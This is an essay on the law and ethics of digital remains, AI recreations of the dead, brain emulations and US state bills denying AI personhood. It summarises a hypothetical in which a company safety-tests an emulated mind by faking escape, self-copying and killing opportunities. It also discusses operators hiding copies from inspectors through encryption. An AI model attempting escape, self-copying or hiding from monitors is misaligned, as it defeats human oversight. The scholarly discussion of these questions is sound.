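The model act ranks the instructions a dead person may have left. A setting in the company's own online tool, such as a menu for naming someone to receive the account, comes first if the user could change it at any time. If there is no such setting, the executor follows the will or another written record. The terms of service come last, and a user's own instruction overrides a clause the user accepted only by agreeing to the terms as a whole. PocketLaw's *User direction for disclosure of digital assets* reproduces the wording of these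 rules.

If the user never consented to disclosing the contents of their messages, the executor generally gets only a list of who wrote to whom and when. Under American law, the German girl's executor would probably have received that list, which might not have answered her parents' question. The company can also hand over a copy of the data instead of giving access to the account, so the USB stick might have been enough.

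Nearly every state has adopted some version of the act. The sponsor of a Massachusetts bill, *An Act clarifying the rights of fiduciaries to access digital assets*, counted Massachusetts among only four jurisdictions without a uniform access law. The state still had none in August 2026, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026* (2026).

The GDPR leaves rules on dead people's data to each EU country. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 lets people leave directives about storing, erasing or passing on their personal data after death, name someone to carry them out, and change those directives at any time. A customer doesn't give a directive about a company's service merely by accepting its terms, and any term that limits these rights is void.

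If the person left no directives, French heirs can get the data they need to settle the estate, as well as digital family mementoes. They can also close accounts and object to further use of the data. This lets them readily stop a company using the data, but they have less power than German heirs to take over an account and use it themselves.

### Speaking in a dead person's voice

Old messages can also be used to build AI simulations of the dead. In 2016 the software developer Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from thousands of text messages by her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. The laws on access govern who can obtain such messages, but not whether anyone may use them to generate new ones as if from the dead person.

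In May 2025, the family of Christopher Pelkey played an AI video of him in an Arizona court at the sentencing of Gabriel Horcasitas, who had shot Pelkey, an army veteran, in a road-rage incident in 2021. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script, based on what she thought he would have said. The figure in the video said it was an AI recreation, told Horcasitas that in another life they might have been friends, and spoke of forgiveness. The judge praised the video and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested, though nobody can tell whether the video affected the sentence.

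Arizona lets a victim's relatives speak at sentencing, so Wales didn't need her brother's permission to address the court. But the video presented her guess about his feelings in his voice. Her guess is somewhat credible because the judge remarked that the video didn't include a request for the maximum sentence, even though the family wanted it. A less scrupulous relative could have used the same software to show Pelkey demanding revenge.

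California passed two laws on digital replicas in 2024, and both took effect in January 2025. One requires consent from the rights holder to make or distribute a realistic digital version of a dead person's voice or appearance in a film, recording or similar work. Anyone who does so without consent owes at least $10,000. The rights belong to the person the deceased transferred them to or, if there was no transfer, to certain close relatives. Protection lasts for 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news, documentary and satire. The law covers only people whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because of their death, so it would probably not have covered Pelkey.

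The other Californian law protects living performers whose contracts let a company use a replica for work they would otherwise have done in person. Such a clause is unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically or a lawyer or union represented the performer.

Denmark's proposed law would prohibit publishing a realistic imitation of a person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. It would protect everybody, famous or not, including foreigners. The protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the person's heirs would presumably decide whether to consent during that time. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* notes that the rule covers publishing a deepfake but not making one. Satire is generally exempt. The law was planned to take effect on 1 July 2026, but a month earlier IP Helpdesk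 (2026) still described it as a proposal.

Cyprus has already enacted a right closely modelled on the one in the Danish bill. It also lasts for 50 years after death, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles* it covers a person's "biometric and behavioural features" as well as their voice. That wording could matter for an emulation, which is supposed to behave like its source even if it has no face.

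The United States has no federal law of this kind. The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness and require platforms to take down AI-generated images that the person hadn't licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Under the version introduced in 2025, the right would pass to heirs or others chosen by the dead person and last for ten years after death. Its holders could then renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after death, if they were still using the voice or likeness publicly.

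The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the 2026 bill that June (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026).

### A brain scan in the estate

None of these laws mentions brain scans. Suppose a man signs a contract with a preservation company, which scans his brain after he dies and stores the file. His will leaves everything to his two daughters and doesn't mention the scan.

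The daughters might not own the file. Heirs inherit what a person had at death, and the company made this file afterwards, from a brain the man had probably donated to it. But the German parents won because they had inherited their daughter's contract, and nobody decided who owned her messages. The man's daughters could likewise take over his contract with the company, and a right to inspect and copy the file might be nearly as useful to them as owning it.

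The American model act would probably cover the scan too. The drafters' comments extend "digital asset" to kinds of electronic record "yet to be invented", provided the person has a right or interest in the record, and the man's contract might give him one. If so, the act would protect his scan less well than his email, because the special rule requiring his consent applies only to messages he sent or received. For other digital assets, the company must normally give the executor what is needed to settle the estate unless the user prohibited disclosure.

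This could be dangerous because executors must usually sell assets if the estate can't otherwise pay its debts, and a scan that could do skilled work might be the most valuable thing the man left. He could prevent a sale by forbidding disclosure in his will. The act also keeps executors bound by their ordinary duties, including confidentiality, and bars them from doing anything with an account that the user couldn't legally have done. But that last limit wouldn't stop an executor from running the scan if the man could lawfully have run it himself while alive.

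It is less clear whether German law would let the daughters start a copy. By the BGH's reasoning, a contract to revive someone looks at least as personal as a contract with a doctor, since the service can be performed only for their father. But a company that only rents out computers could argue, as the Oldenburg judges found of Instagram, that it provides the same technical service to everyone. On that view, the daughters could run the copy because their father had never forbidden it.

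I think the comparison with a doctor is better. A widow who posts from her husband's account decides what the posts say, and she can stop whenever she likes without harming him. Daughters who ran their father's scan might create someone who could speak for himself and suffer. A will that doesn't mention running the scan is a poor basis for doing that, as a vague research consent would be.

French law has a safer default, since the daughters could object to any further use of the data, which should include running it. But they could also close the account, which could destroy his only scan. He could prevent this by leaving a directive under French law that orders the company to keep the file or names someone other than his daughters to decide. Using a directive to control whether the scan is run would still require a slightly broad reading of the law, because directives concern storage, erasure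 and disclosure.

The GDPR would not protect the man after his death. Like the US research rules, it might protect living relatives whose secrets were in the file, but it wouldn't let his daughters object on his behalf.

The laws on replicas would do little to stop anyone running the scan. The Danish and Cypriot rules wouldn't apply until someone made the imitation public, so a company could run the scan privately. California's law covers making a replica as well as distributing it, but only in films, recordings and similar works, and only if the replica reproduces a recognisable voice or appearance. It wouldn't cover a copy that had all the man's memories but was used to do someone's accounts and typed its answers.

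The daughters also have their own interests. They have inherited their father's house, and if a court treated the copy as their father, he might want it back, so they have a financial reason never to run the scan. They might also want to run it briefly to find out where he kept his savings. Pelkey's sister had little to gain from having her brother's likeness express forgiveness, but heirs deciding about a scan could gain or lose a great deal. The man would do better to give the decision to someone who inherits nothing.

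### Owning someone who can object

In the Amazon comedy *Upload*, a man called Nathan agrees, while dying on a hospital trolley, to live on as software run by a company called Horizen. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin use the series to show how existing copyright and contract law could affect a copy. Nathan's girlfriend pays for his account and controls what he wears, eats and buys, and an upload can disappear if the living customer cancels.

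Under copyright law, Nathan couldn't own anything he created. The US Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Marinotti and Lubin also cite a Chinese court that accepted copyright in articles written by an AI system but gave it to Tencent, the company behind the system. In the series, Horizen likewise owns everything the uploads make. An operator could therefore profit from a dead novelist's new books while the mind that wrote them received nothing. If US courts treated the books as machine-made, they might have no copyright, but the operator could still sell them and the uploaded mind would be no better off.

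Contract law would help Horizen too. A California court won't strike down a take-it-or-leave-it contract just because one side had no bargaining power. The terms must also be unfairly harsh. Marinotti and Lubin argue that if courts don't regard uploads as people, they won't count harm to an upload as harshness. This seems too pessimistic to me, because Californian courts judge fairness as of the date of the contract, when Nathan was still a living person. A judge could find it harsh to make a dying man give up every future right. But after his death, his estate would probably have to bring the case, and his heirs might not want to sue if they were paying for his account and enjoying his company.

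The laws on access could give similar power to well-meaning families. They let heirs take over a dead person's contract, inspect the file and sometimes have it deleted, which is reasonable while the file is only a record. Once the file has been run, the same powers would let a daughter read her father's thoughts or end his existence by closing an account. His own order to erase his data ten years after his death would protect his privacy if the scan was only stored, but it might kill a copy that had been running for nine years.

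Laws on likeness could even stop a copy from speaking in public. If the copy wanted to give an interview in its source's voice, a law like Denmark's might treat the interview as publishing an imitation of a dead man, so his daughters could refuse consent. Even if they consented, the copy might have no right to object if they licensed the same voice to an advertiser. Fifty years after his death, anyone could use the voice, including a fraudster pretending to be the copy, even if the copy still spoke with it.

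## Protections proposed for emulated people

Laws on data and likeness protect the person who was copied and their heirs, and some of these laws could leave the copy worse off. A few philosophers and economists have proposed protections for the copy itself, but none of these proposals is law, and several are only a sentence or two long. They differ most on who should be trusted with the power to shut a copy down.

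### When nobody knows whether a copy can suffer

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, set out many of the basic proposals in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). He argues that we should assume an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. A laboratory should therefore give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that even if we doubt that emulated people feel anything or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do."

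One argument for treating copies as if they can feel is that people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer, and nobody can easily prove it. Someone who mistakes a feeling copy for a file may torture it, while the opposite mistake only wastes effort. But if a hospital had to keep 10,000 unfeeling programs running as patients, it could take a lot of money away from patients who certainly do feel. The principle is most convincing when caution takes little money or effort, as with virtual painkillers.

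Sandberg hopes that a human emulation could eventually provide better evidence, because researchers could ask it whether it feels conscious or is in pain. Its answers about pain would at least show researchers what to avoid if it feels anything. Its answer about consciousness would be much weaker evidence, since a faithful copy of somebody who believes they are conscious would say yes even if it felt nothing.

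In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests a moral rule under which deleting an emulation is "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because somebody can restore it from a backup. This is plausible for a copy deleted a second after its last backup, but a copy that had been running for a year since then would lose that year. The rule also doesn't cover pain, so an operator who tormented a copy and then restored it would have done no damage under the rule.

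Early scans would probably produce flawed copies. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would have a duty to look after brain-damaged emulations and that it might be unethical to switch them off. BioEdge quotes him as saying that if doctors may not withdraw life support from a person in the same condition, laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" that need significant resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and contribute nothing to research. Laboratories might hide failed emulations to avoid having to maintain them.

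Storage would make the duty to treat a damaged copy cheaper to meet, because the copy can wait for a cure without aging. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends that developers keep enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems later, and suggests spending perhaps 0.1 percent of the budget on it. An operator could do the same for a damaged copy. The risk is that nobody would repair it once a better copy was working. BioEdge asks whether stored emulations could demand to be run from time to time, but waking a badly damaged copy might only hurt it. Regularly reviewing whether engineers could now repair it would be kinder and cost less.

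Backups also raise the question of whether an emulated person could volunteer for a lethal experiment. Current research ethics rules out some experiments even on willing scientists. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", in which they lose only the memories formed since their last backup. It is still unclear whether that makes such an experiment acceptable. The restored copy would remember volunteering but not the pain, so its willingness to volunteer again would be poor evidence that the first experiment was acceptable.

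The philosopher Thomas Metzinger opposes creating such minds at all. An early version of his argument, quoted in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, compares the first conscious machines to infants whom scientists had engineered to have mental deficits. In his view, no ethics committee would approve that experiment, and the machines would have no representatives on the committee. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

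Chomanski objects to any outright ban because it would give up the benefits of emulation and could leave the field to unscrupulous people working illegally. Sandberg told Live Science that reasoning alone won't settle whether software can suffer and that "We have to build these systems." If he is right, another problem is that the moratorium could end in 2050 with the question as open as it is now.

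A moratorium on human emulation would sacrifice fairly little, because nobody is close to running a human brain and a well-preserved one should lose little from the delay. A narrower ban could apply only to running whole brains, allowing scanning and work on small circuits to continue.

### Speed, privacy and hardware

In a 2013 talk reported by io9, Sandberg asked whether an emulated person should have a right to live in real time. A copy run much slower or faster than that would be isolated even if nobody cut its connection to the world. At a hundredth of normal speed, a conversation that lasted ten minutes for the copy would take its daughter nearly 17 hours. At a thousand times normal speed, the copy would wait more than two and a half years for a reply she sent the next morning.

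Running a copy in real time costs money, and an absolute right to it would rule out the slower speeds that might keep a copy with little money from being paused. Guaranteeing a copy some real-time hours each week, at times it chose, would let it stay in touch with people at a fraction of the cost.

Sandberg also worried that anyone with access to the system could change or erase a copy's mind, or duplicate it without leaving a trace. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg called for strict privacy, perhaps with encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware. He also wanted emulated people to have legal protection for the hardware they run on, or to own it, because it is "in a sense their physical bodies".

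Encrypted simulation would run a copy by computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, so the operator could store the copy's whole mind without being able to read its thoughts. However, this method makes most computing thousands of times slower, and a human emulation would strain computers even without it. A tamper-resistant chip, which decrypts the data only inside itself, would be much faster. It could also count the copy's steps and block out-of-date states from loading, so the operator couldn't secretly reset the copy to an earlier point. But the operator could still switch the chip off and would control everything the copy saw and heard.

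Encryption that protects emulated people from a prying operator would also block inspectors. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to monitor privately owned computers, since somebody could use one to create, imprison and mistreat minds without anyone noticing. They suggest something like child protection services. The inspector could itself be a digital mind with full access, which would report any crime and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code would be published so that anyone could check it.

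This is an ingenious way to protect secrets, but if the inspector is conscious, every inspection ends with a partial death. An operator mistreating copies could also encrypt them to hide them from the inspector. It might be better for an independent trustee to hold each copy's decryption key, without giving the operator access, and to open the file if the copy asked for help or stopped sending messages.

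Owning its hardware would protect a copy from an operator's creditors, but the copy would have to pay for electricity and repairs. An emulation might also run across thousands of shared machines and move between them from hour to hour. A legal right to a minimum amount of computing, wherever the machines were, would probably be more useful than owning particular machines.

### Protecting copies from their protectors

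Chomanski objects that ordinary people would have to enforce Sandberg's protections, which exist because ordinary people can't be trusted with that much power over emulated people. The objection is stronger against laws than against encryption, which works whether or not the operator is honest. Somebody still has to install the encryption and hold the key, though.

Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if they lack something they need to flourish, only the other person can supply it, and that person is free to withhold it. A copy that needs computing power from a single operator meets all three conditions. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a copy becomes less vulnerable if more independent operators can supply it, if rules limit their freedom to refuse, or if what they supply becomes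 less essential.

A copy has no say before somebody creates it, and it could depend on other people for its whole existence. Airline passengers also trust others with their lives, but they choose to, and only for a few hours. If the copy is the same person as the source, the source could choose a protector before the scan, which Chomanski thinks would make things easier.

In Chomanski's story, a genie offers Balthasar a child on condition that he holds a device that can kill the child. Chomanski also asks whether the genie may make this offer. This is a question about institutions, because the genie is setting up a system that gives one person such power over another. In the real world, that system would need ways to vet the people who receive the power, monitor how they use it and punish those who abuse it.

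Governments could vet anyone who wants to create emulations by requiring a license, as some philosophers have proposed for parents. Chomanski expects companies that make money from copies to capture the licensing body. This is a real danger, but industries also influence the licensing of surgeons and pilots, and few patients or passengers would want that licensing abolished.

Chomanski doubts that the state would monitor operators any better, partly because of the poor evidence on review boards and child protection. American animal welfare law is another discouraging precedent because it excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and some scholars say that officials underenforce the rest. A law on emulations could likewise exempt the copies that earned the most money. Voters could object, but he points out that most know little about even basic policy and might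 not care enough about copies to find out.

Researchers could also adopt their own rules, but so far they have mostly agreed on which questions to answer. As of August 2026, the summary of the Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* lists four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. In it, the foundation asks who would be responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing and insists on an answer before the technology matures. The foundation calls the framework a "living document" and invites comments. The summary doesn't specify who must consent before a copy runs or how they could withdraw. Such principles are voluntary, but funders could make them binding by refusing money to laboratories that don't follow them.

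Chomanski prefers to protect emulated people through competition, and sketches two ways to do it. If emulated people could earn money, they could pay private agencies to protect them and switch to a rival if the service was poor. Agencies would look for mistreated copies because each would be a potential customer, and might find secret laboratories by their electricity use. If emulated people could also choose their citizenship, states would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

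Competing protection agencies would work best for a copy that was running, well paid and free to move. A paused copy can't earn, complain or change agencies. Before being paused, it could arrange for an agency to investigate whenever its regular messages stopped, but the agency would need payment in advance and a legal right to examine the operator's computers. Agencies would have no financial reason to compete for a copy with no money, however badly its operator treated it.

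A copy that can't move its own data is even worse off, because every rival agency would need the same operator to release the file. Ten agencies wouldn't make this copy any less vulnerable by Chomanski's definition. Citizenship has the same weakness. A copy on a server in Nevada might become Estonian, but Estonia would still have to get the file out of Nevada. States might also compete for operators instead of copies, and Chomanski acknowledges that they could attract research by narrowing their definition of abuse.

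His proposal for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, would better suit human copies that are paused or penniless. Outsiders could sue an operator on an animal's behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that people who profit from lawsuits would have a financial interest in abuse continuing, and suggests that companies insuring the operators might help limit this. A human copy could have the same kind of representative, preferably paid a salary instead of a share of the damages. Competing agencies couldn't do much good unless the law also made operators release a copy's file on request.

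### Leaving for good

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill propose a short list of protections in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), including a possible ban on attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. They offer the ban as an example of a rule to consider early, even if it sounds far-fetched, and don't argue for it at length. The ban would spare people from having an unwanted copy who knew their secrets.

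As worded, the proposed rule would not cover people who died before being scanned, and the first emulation will most likely come from such a person. A better rule would also forbid running a dead person's scan without their recorded consent. It would also need to define "simulate", which might otherwise cover a chatbot that imitates a politician.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently. Somebody could easily resurrect a deleted digital person from a saved file, so the law might prohibit reloading a copy that had objected to being reloaded.

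An operator could get around a ban on restarting a copy that had objected by loading a state saved an hour before the objection and arguing that this version had never refused. If the ban also covered the original scan, one unhappy copy could prevent the source from ever being revived again. A reasonable compromise would apply the ban to every state saved since that copy first woke. The source's instructions would still determine whether anyone could start again from the scan, but whoever represented the source would have to hear why the earlier copy had wanted to leave.

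Some proposals would set minimum standards for the minds that anyone may create. Under these standards, a sentient digital mind should be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons and say that it wants to leave. Companies would have commercial reasons to violate them, for example by training a mind to prefer servitude or to deny that it feels anything. An operator could edit a copy of a human mind to produce the same effects.

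One of Bostrom and Shulman's safeguards could expose edits an operator makes to a copy, such as making it more obedient. An earlier saved state of the mind would observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. On meeting the more obedient copy, the earlier version could say that it was horrified. But the edited copy might like its new self, and the veto would then undo somebody against their will. Testing a small change for a few minutes, with the copy's agreement, would be safer than asking for a veto after a year.

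Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy could amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind. Even legal copying could cause political problems. Sandberg told Live Science that a person might stuff a ballot box with copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that democracies would have to regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They would consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though those copies had the same moral status as anyone else. Limiting their political power would punish the copies for their maker's crime, so it would be fairer to control how many copies an operator may start.

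*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that our ideas of rights and consent come from a world of humans and other animals, so talk of adapting them to digital minds greatly understates the problem. The objection is stronger for an AI built from scratch than for a copy of a human brain, which would start with the fears and attachments that those ideas evolved to protect. It becomes stronger for a copy once an operator has edited it.

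### Consent after years of testing

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company in 2080 that edits and tests an emulation for safety, trying to align its goals with human values. The company, OpenMind, builds the emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. It makes her believe she has escaped, gives her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain when she chooses badly. One stage of this lasts about 10 million years for Emma and just under two years for the company.

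Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that OpenMind plausibly commits, including deception, brainwashing, confinement, constant surveillance and the destruction of many earlier versions of Emma. They argue that ordinary safety testing could easily involve each one, and that a company would have to avoid or justify them all, though they don't predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten. Saving early versions as backups instead of deleting them wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody would have to decide what to do with the backups.

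Emma's consent wouldn't solve the problem either. She can't agree to the process that first makes her able to agree, and she can't be well informed while the tests depend on deceiving her. Because the testing mostly benefits other people, the standard for consent should be high, as it is for someone donating a kidney to a stranger. Her mind also changes so much during the process that her agreement at one point doesn't show that she still agrees later.

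A copy of one competent adult would avoid the first difficulty. It would wake with a complete set of values, and the operator could ask the source for consent beforehand and the copy within minutes of its waking. The other difficulties would return as soon as the operator began secret tests or edits. An operator could reasonably ask a copy to accept tests without knowing when they would happen, as pilots accept surprise drills, but only if the copy could refuse and keep running.

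OpenMind might argue that a kinder company would lose the race to a crueller one. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Even if OpenMind gave Emma enough pleasure to outweigh her suffering, that wouldn't undo the wrongs, and it couldn't compensate the earlier Emmas, who no longer exist.

Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", which humans can't undergo or even imagine. These are a problem for Sandberg's analogy, which uses the original's mental life as a guide to what could hurt the copy. The analogy may also be a poor guide for a copy that has spent a million years in a laboratory, since it may no longer have much in common with its original.

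### Copies as workers

The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most detailed forecast of how copies might live. It describes a future economy dominated by emulated people, or "ems", mostly copied from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive humans. Employers can copy a good worker whenever they need another, so wages fall close to the cost of running an em. Ems work most of their waking hours. Many are short-lived copies that do a single task and then either end or retire to run at a slower speed. Hanson predicts this would happen without strong regulation, and thinks many ems would find their lives worth living.

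Bradley and Saad cite Hanson's book for several of Emma's working conditions. OpenMind resets her to earlier, more productive states, and finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. It plans to give parts of larger problems to copies that exist only long enough to solve them. Emma also has no guarantee of fair pay.

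Bostrom and Shulman hold that a digital mind capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it, but they think consent isn't enough. Suppose a company offers work for no more than the cost of running the worker. Of 1,000 people, 999 refuse and one accepts, and the company starts a million copies of that one. Every worker has consented, but the refusals, which would normally have forced the company to improve its offer, have had no effect on anyone's pay.

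The subsistence wages Hanson predicts would also undermine the protection agencies Chomanski proposes. An em that earned only its running costs couldn't pay an agency, and one that demanded more could lose its job to a more compliant copy. A minimum wage for copies would help those who had work, and Bostrom and Shulman mention minimum wage laws among the rules that might need to apply inside computers. It would also lead companies to make fewer copies. Never creating a copy is less troubling than leaving a human unemployed, but a running copy that lost its job could die if it couldn't pay for its computing.

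"Lena", a short story by qntm, depicts much worse conditions. It takes the form of an encyclopedia article about Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. Researchers scan his brain in 2031, while he is alive, and produce the first brain image that runs properly. At first, laboratories duplicate it only with permission from him or the organisation he sets up to manage it. Then others share it without permission. He tries to stop them, but American courts rule that he has no right to control how people use the image. After his death, companies and researchers continue to start new copies.

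Most of Hanson's ems work in a labour market and can build a reputation over a career, but Acevedo's copies are unpaid and each one starts from the same day in 2031. He was excited about the project when the researchers scanned him, so his copies wake up willing to help. Operators have learned to tell them the year is 2033, because a later date prompts awkward questions.

The story shows how a rule that seems protective could fail, though it is not evidence of what real courts or companies would do. If the law required an operator to ask each copy for consent when it woke, Acevedo's copies would probably say yes, because they don't know how long ago the scan took place or what happened to the others. For the rule to work, an independent person would also have to tell each copy the true date, how many others had run, what they were asked to do and whether any had wanted to stop, since the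 operator controls everything else the copy can see.

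## Laws that deny personhood to AI and their effect on an emulated person

Suppose an outsider tells a copy the true date and what happened to the copies before it, and the copy then refuses to work. The refusal has little legal force unless the copy is a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) gives the conventional definition of a legal person as anything that has legal rights or duties, which already includes companies, cities and ships.

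The legal scholar Visa Kurki treats personhood as a bundle of powers and protections, none of which is essential. Adults can sign contracts, sue and be held responsible for crimes. Infants can't, but they can own property, nobody can own them, and a guardian can sue on their behalf. An emulated person with nothing from this bundle would be somebody's property. It would have no right to refuse a task, sue its operator or own its hardware, and a judge couldn't appoint a guardian for it because it wouldn't be a legal person.

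Three American states have passed laws that deny personhood to AI, and others have considered similar laws. The sponsors were worried about chatbots, rivers and farm animals, but the wording of the laws could also cover a copy of a human brain.

### Idaho, Utah and Tennessee

Idaho's law, in force since July 2022, bars granting personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had raised the issue with her. She warned colleagues about an orangutan that had supposedly kept its legal personhood after moving to Florida, and about a planned robot brothel in Texas. Her first draft denied personhood to all "animals", which would have included people, so she added "nonhuman" a few days later.

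The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) doesn't define artificial intelligence. A copy's lawyer could argue that its intelligence is natural because it developed in a human brain, and that only the machinery is artificial. The state could reply that a server is an inanimate object whatever it runs. The lawyer might have a stronger argument based on the statute's use of the word "granted". If the copy is legally the same person as its source, it has been a person since the source's birth, and a court that recognized this wouldn't be granting it personhood.

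Under *Legal Personhood* (2024), in the Utah Code, courts, legislators and agencies may neither grant personhood to AI or inanimate objects nor recognize it in them. The law doesn't define AI, but it defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. If surgeons gradually replaced a patient's neurons with chips, the patient would presumably still belong to the species, because the rest of the body would be alive. The same mind running on a server would probably count as AI or as an inanimate object.

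The sponsor, Walt Brooks, laughed when a constituent suggested the bill, then read about campaigns to win personhood for a river and an elephant. He accused environmentalists of using personhood "as a weapon". An animal rights group challenged the law in January 2025, but a trial court dismissed the case that May without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, Utah's code gives "unborn persons" the same right to life as people who have been born. An embryo that has never had a thought could therefore have stronger legal protection than a copy with seventy years of memories.

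Tennessee's law is the hardest for a copy to avoid. Since April 2026, the word "person" in the state's code has excluded AI, algorithms, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine", according to FastDemocracy, which records votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6. An emulation is a software program, so the law would exclude a copy even if a court decided it wasn't artificial intelligence. But the definition applies only to the state's statutes, and unlike Utah's law, Tennessee's doesn't expressly stop a judge from recognising a copy's rights under the state constitution.

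Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) includes the suicides of people who had become attached to chatbots among the sponsors' reasons. One sponsor, Mark Pody, wanted to separate machines from "God-created life". An emulation is hard to place in either category because its memories and character would come from a human life.

### Declaring that software cannot feel

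The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further. It defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. A copy's lawyer could argue that an emulation thinks rather than simulates thinking. That probably wouldn't help, because the definition covers anything *capable* of simulating thought, and a mind that can really solve a problem can also produce the outputs a simulation would.

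Even the bill's friendlier critics think the definition is too broad. Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that it would include spellcheck and satellite navigation (Evans, 2025, *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*). The sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, promised to tighten it. He could exempt emulations of particular human brains at the same time, though the exemption would need a technical test to stop companies from relabelling their chatbots as emulations.

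The bill would also declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under Ohio law. A judge would have to treat a copy as unable to feel, even given overwhelming evidence that it was in agony. Claggett told Evans he was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". Sandberg's proposal to assume that an emulation can suffer would let researchers correct a mistake, but this declaration would stand whatever they discovered.

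Claggett's more practical aim is to stop people from blaming their software for harm they cause, so the bill makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for that harm. It also bars AI systems from marrying, owning property or running companies, so an emulated man would lose his marriage and his savings even if his wife still regarded him as her husband. Owners would have to maintain "proper oversight and control" over any system that could affect people's welfare. An operator who gave a copy privacy, or let it leave, might therefore be negligent.

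Ohio's bill has made little progress. By July 2026 the committee considering it had held no hearing since 13 November 2025, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). Missouri's "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which used nearly the same definition (Missouri House of Representatives, *House Bill No. 1769*), died when the 2026 session ended. Ungovr attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

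Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill denying personhood to AI systems, inanimate objects and other nonhuman things, LexBlog reported. The bill could cover an emulation as either an AI system or an object. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill reached the Senate's floor calendar in April 2026 but didn't become law. Maynard hoped to bring back some of his AI proposals, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

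### A new person or the old one

Writers who favour personhood for copies disagree about whether a copy would be a new legal person or the same one as its source. In *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) proposes that a court could either treat revival as a birth outside the womb and issue a new birth certificate, or retroactively cancel the source's death certificate. Death means the irreversible end of brain function, and Rothblatt argues that a person's consciousness hasn't irreversibly ended if it later resumes in a computer. She compares the computer to a mechanical heart, which doesn't make its owner any less alive.

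Issuing a birth certificate is easier to administer than cancelling a death certificate. Cancelling one after thirty years could undo an inheritance or a widow's second marriage, so a court would have to protect everyone who had relied on the death. Utah's law would block both routes, since the court would be either granting personhood or recognising it. In Idaho, only cancelling the death certificate might work.

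Rothblatt would let several copies share one legal identity. She argues that people already have conflicting thoughts and feelings and still count as one person. But two copies could each sign a contract that contradicts the other's, whereas a man who is undecided about selling his house can't both sell it and keep living in it. Rothblatt expects most copies to keep their shared identity. Any that wanted to separate could go to court with evidence from psychologists that they had become different people, a process she compares to no-fault divorce.

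Under this process, psychologists might find that a newly woken copy wasn't yet a separate person, because it would differ very little from the others. But if the others had agreed to its deletion, it would need independent protection most on its first day. A right to refuse deletion shouldn't depend on passing a test of personality.

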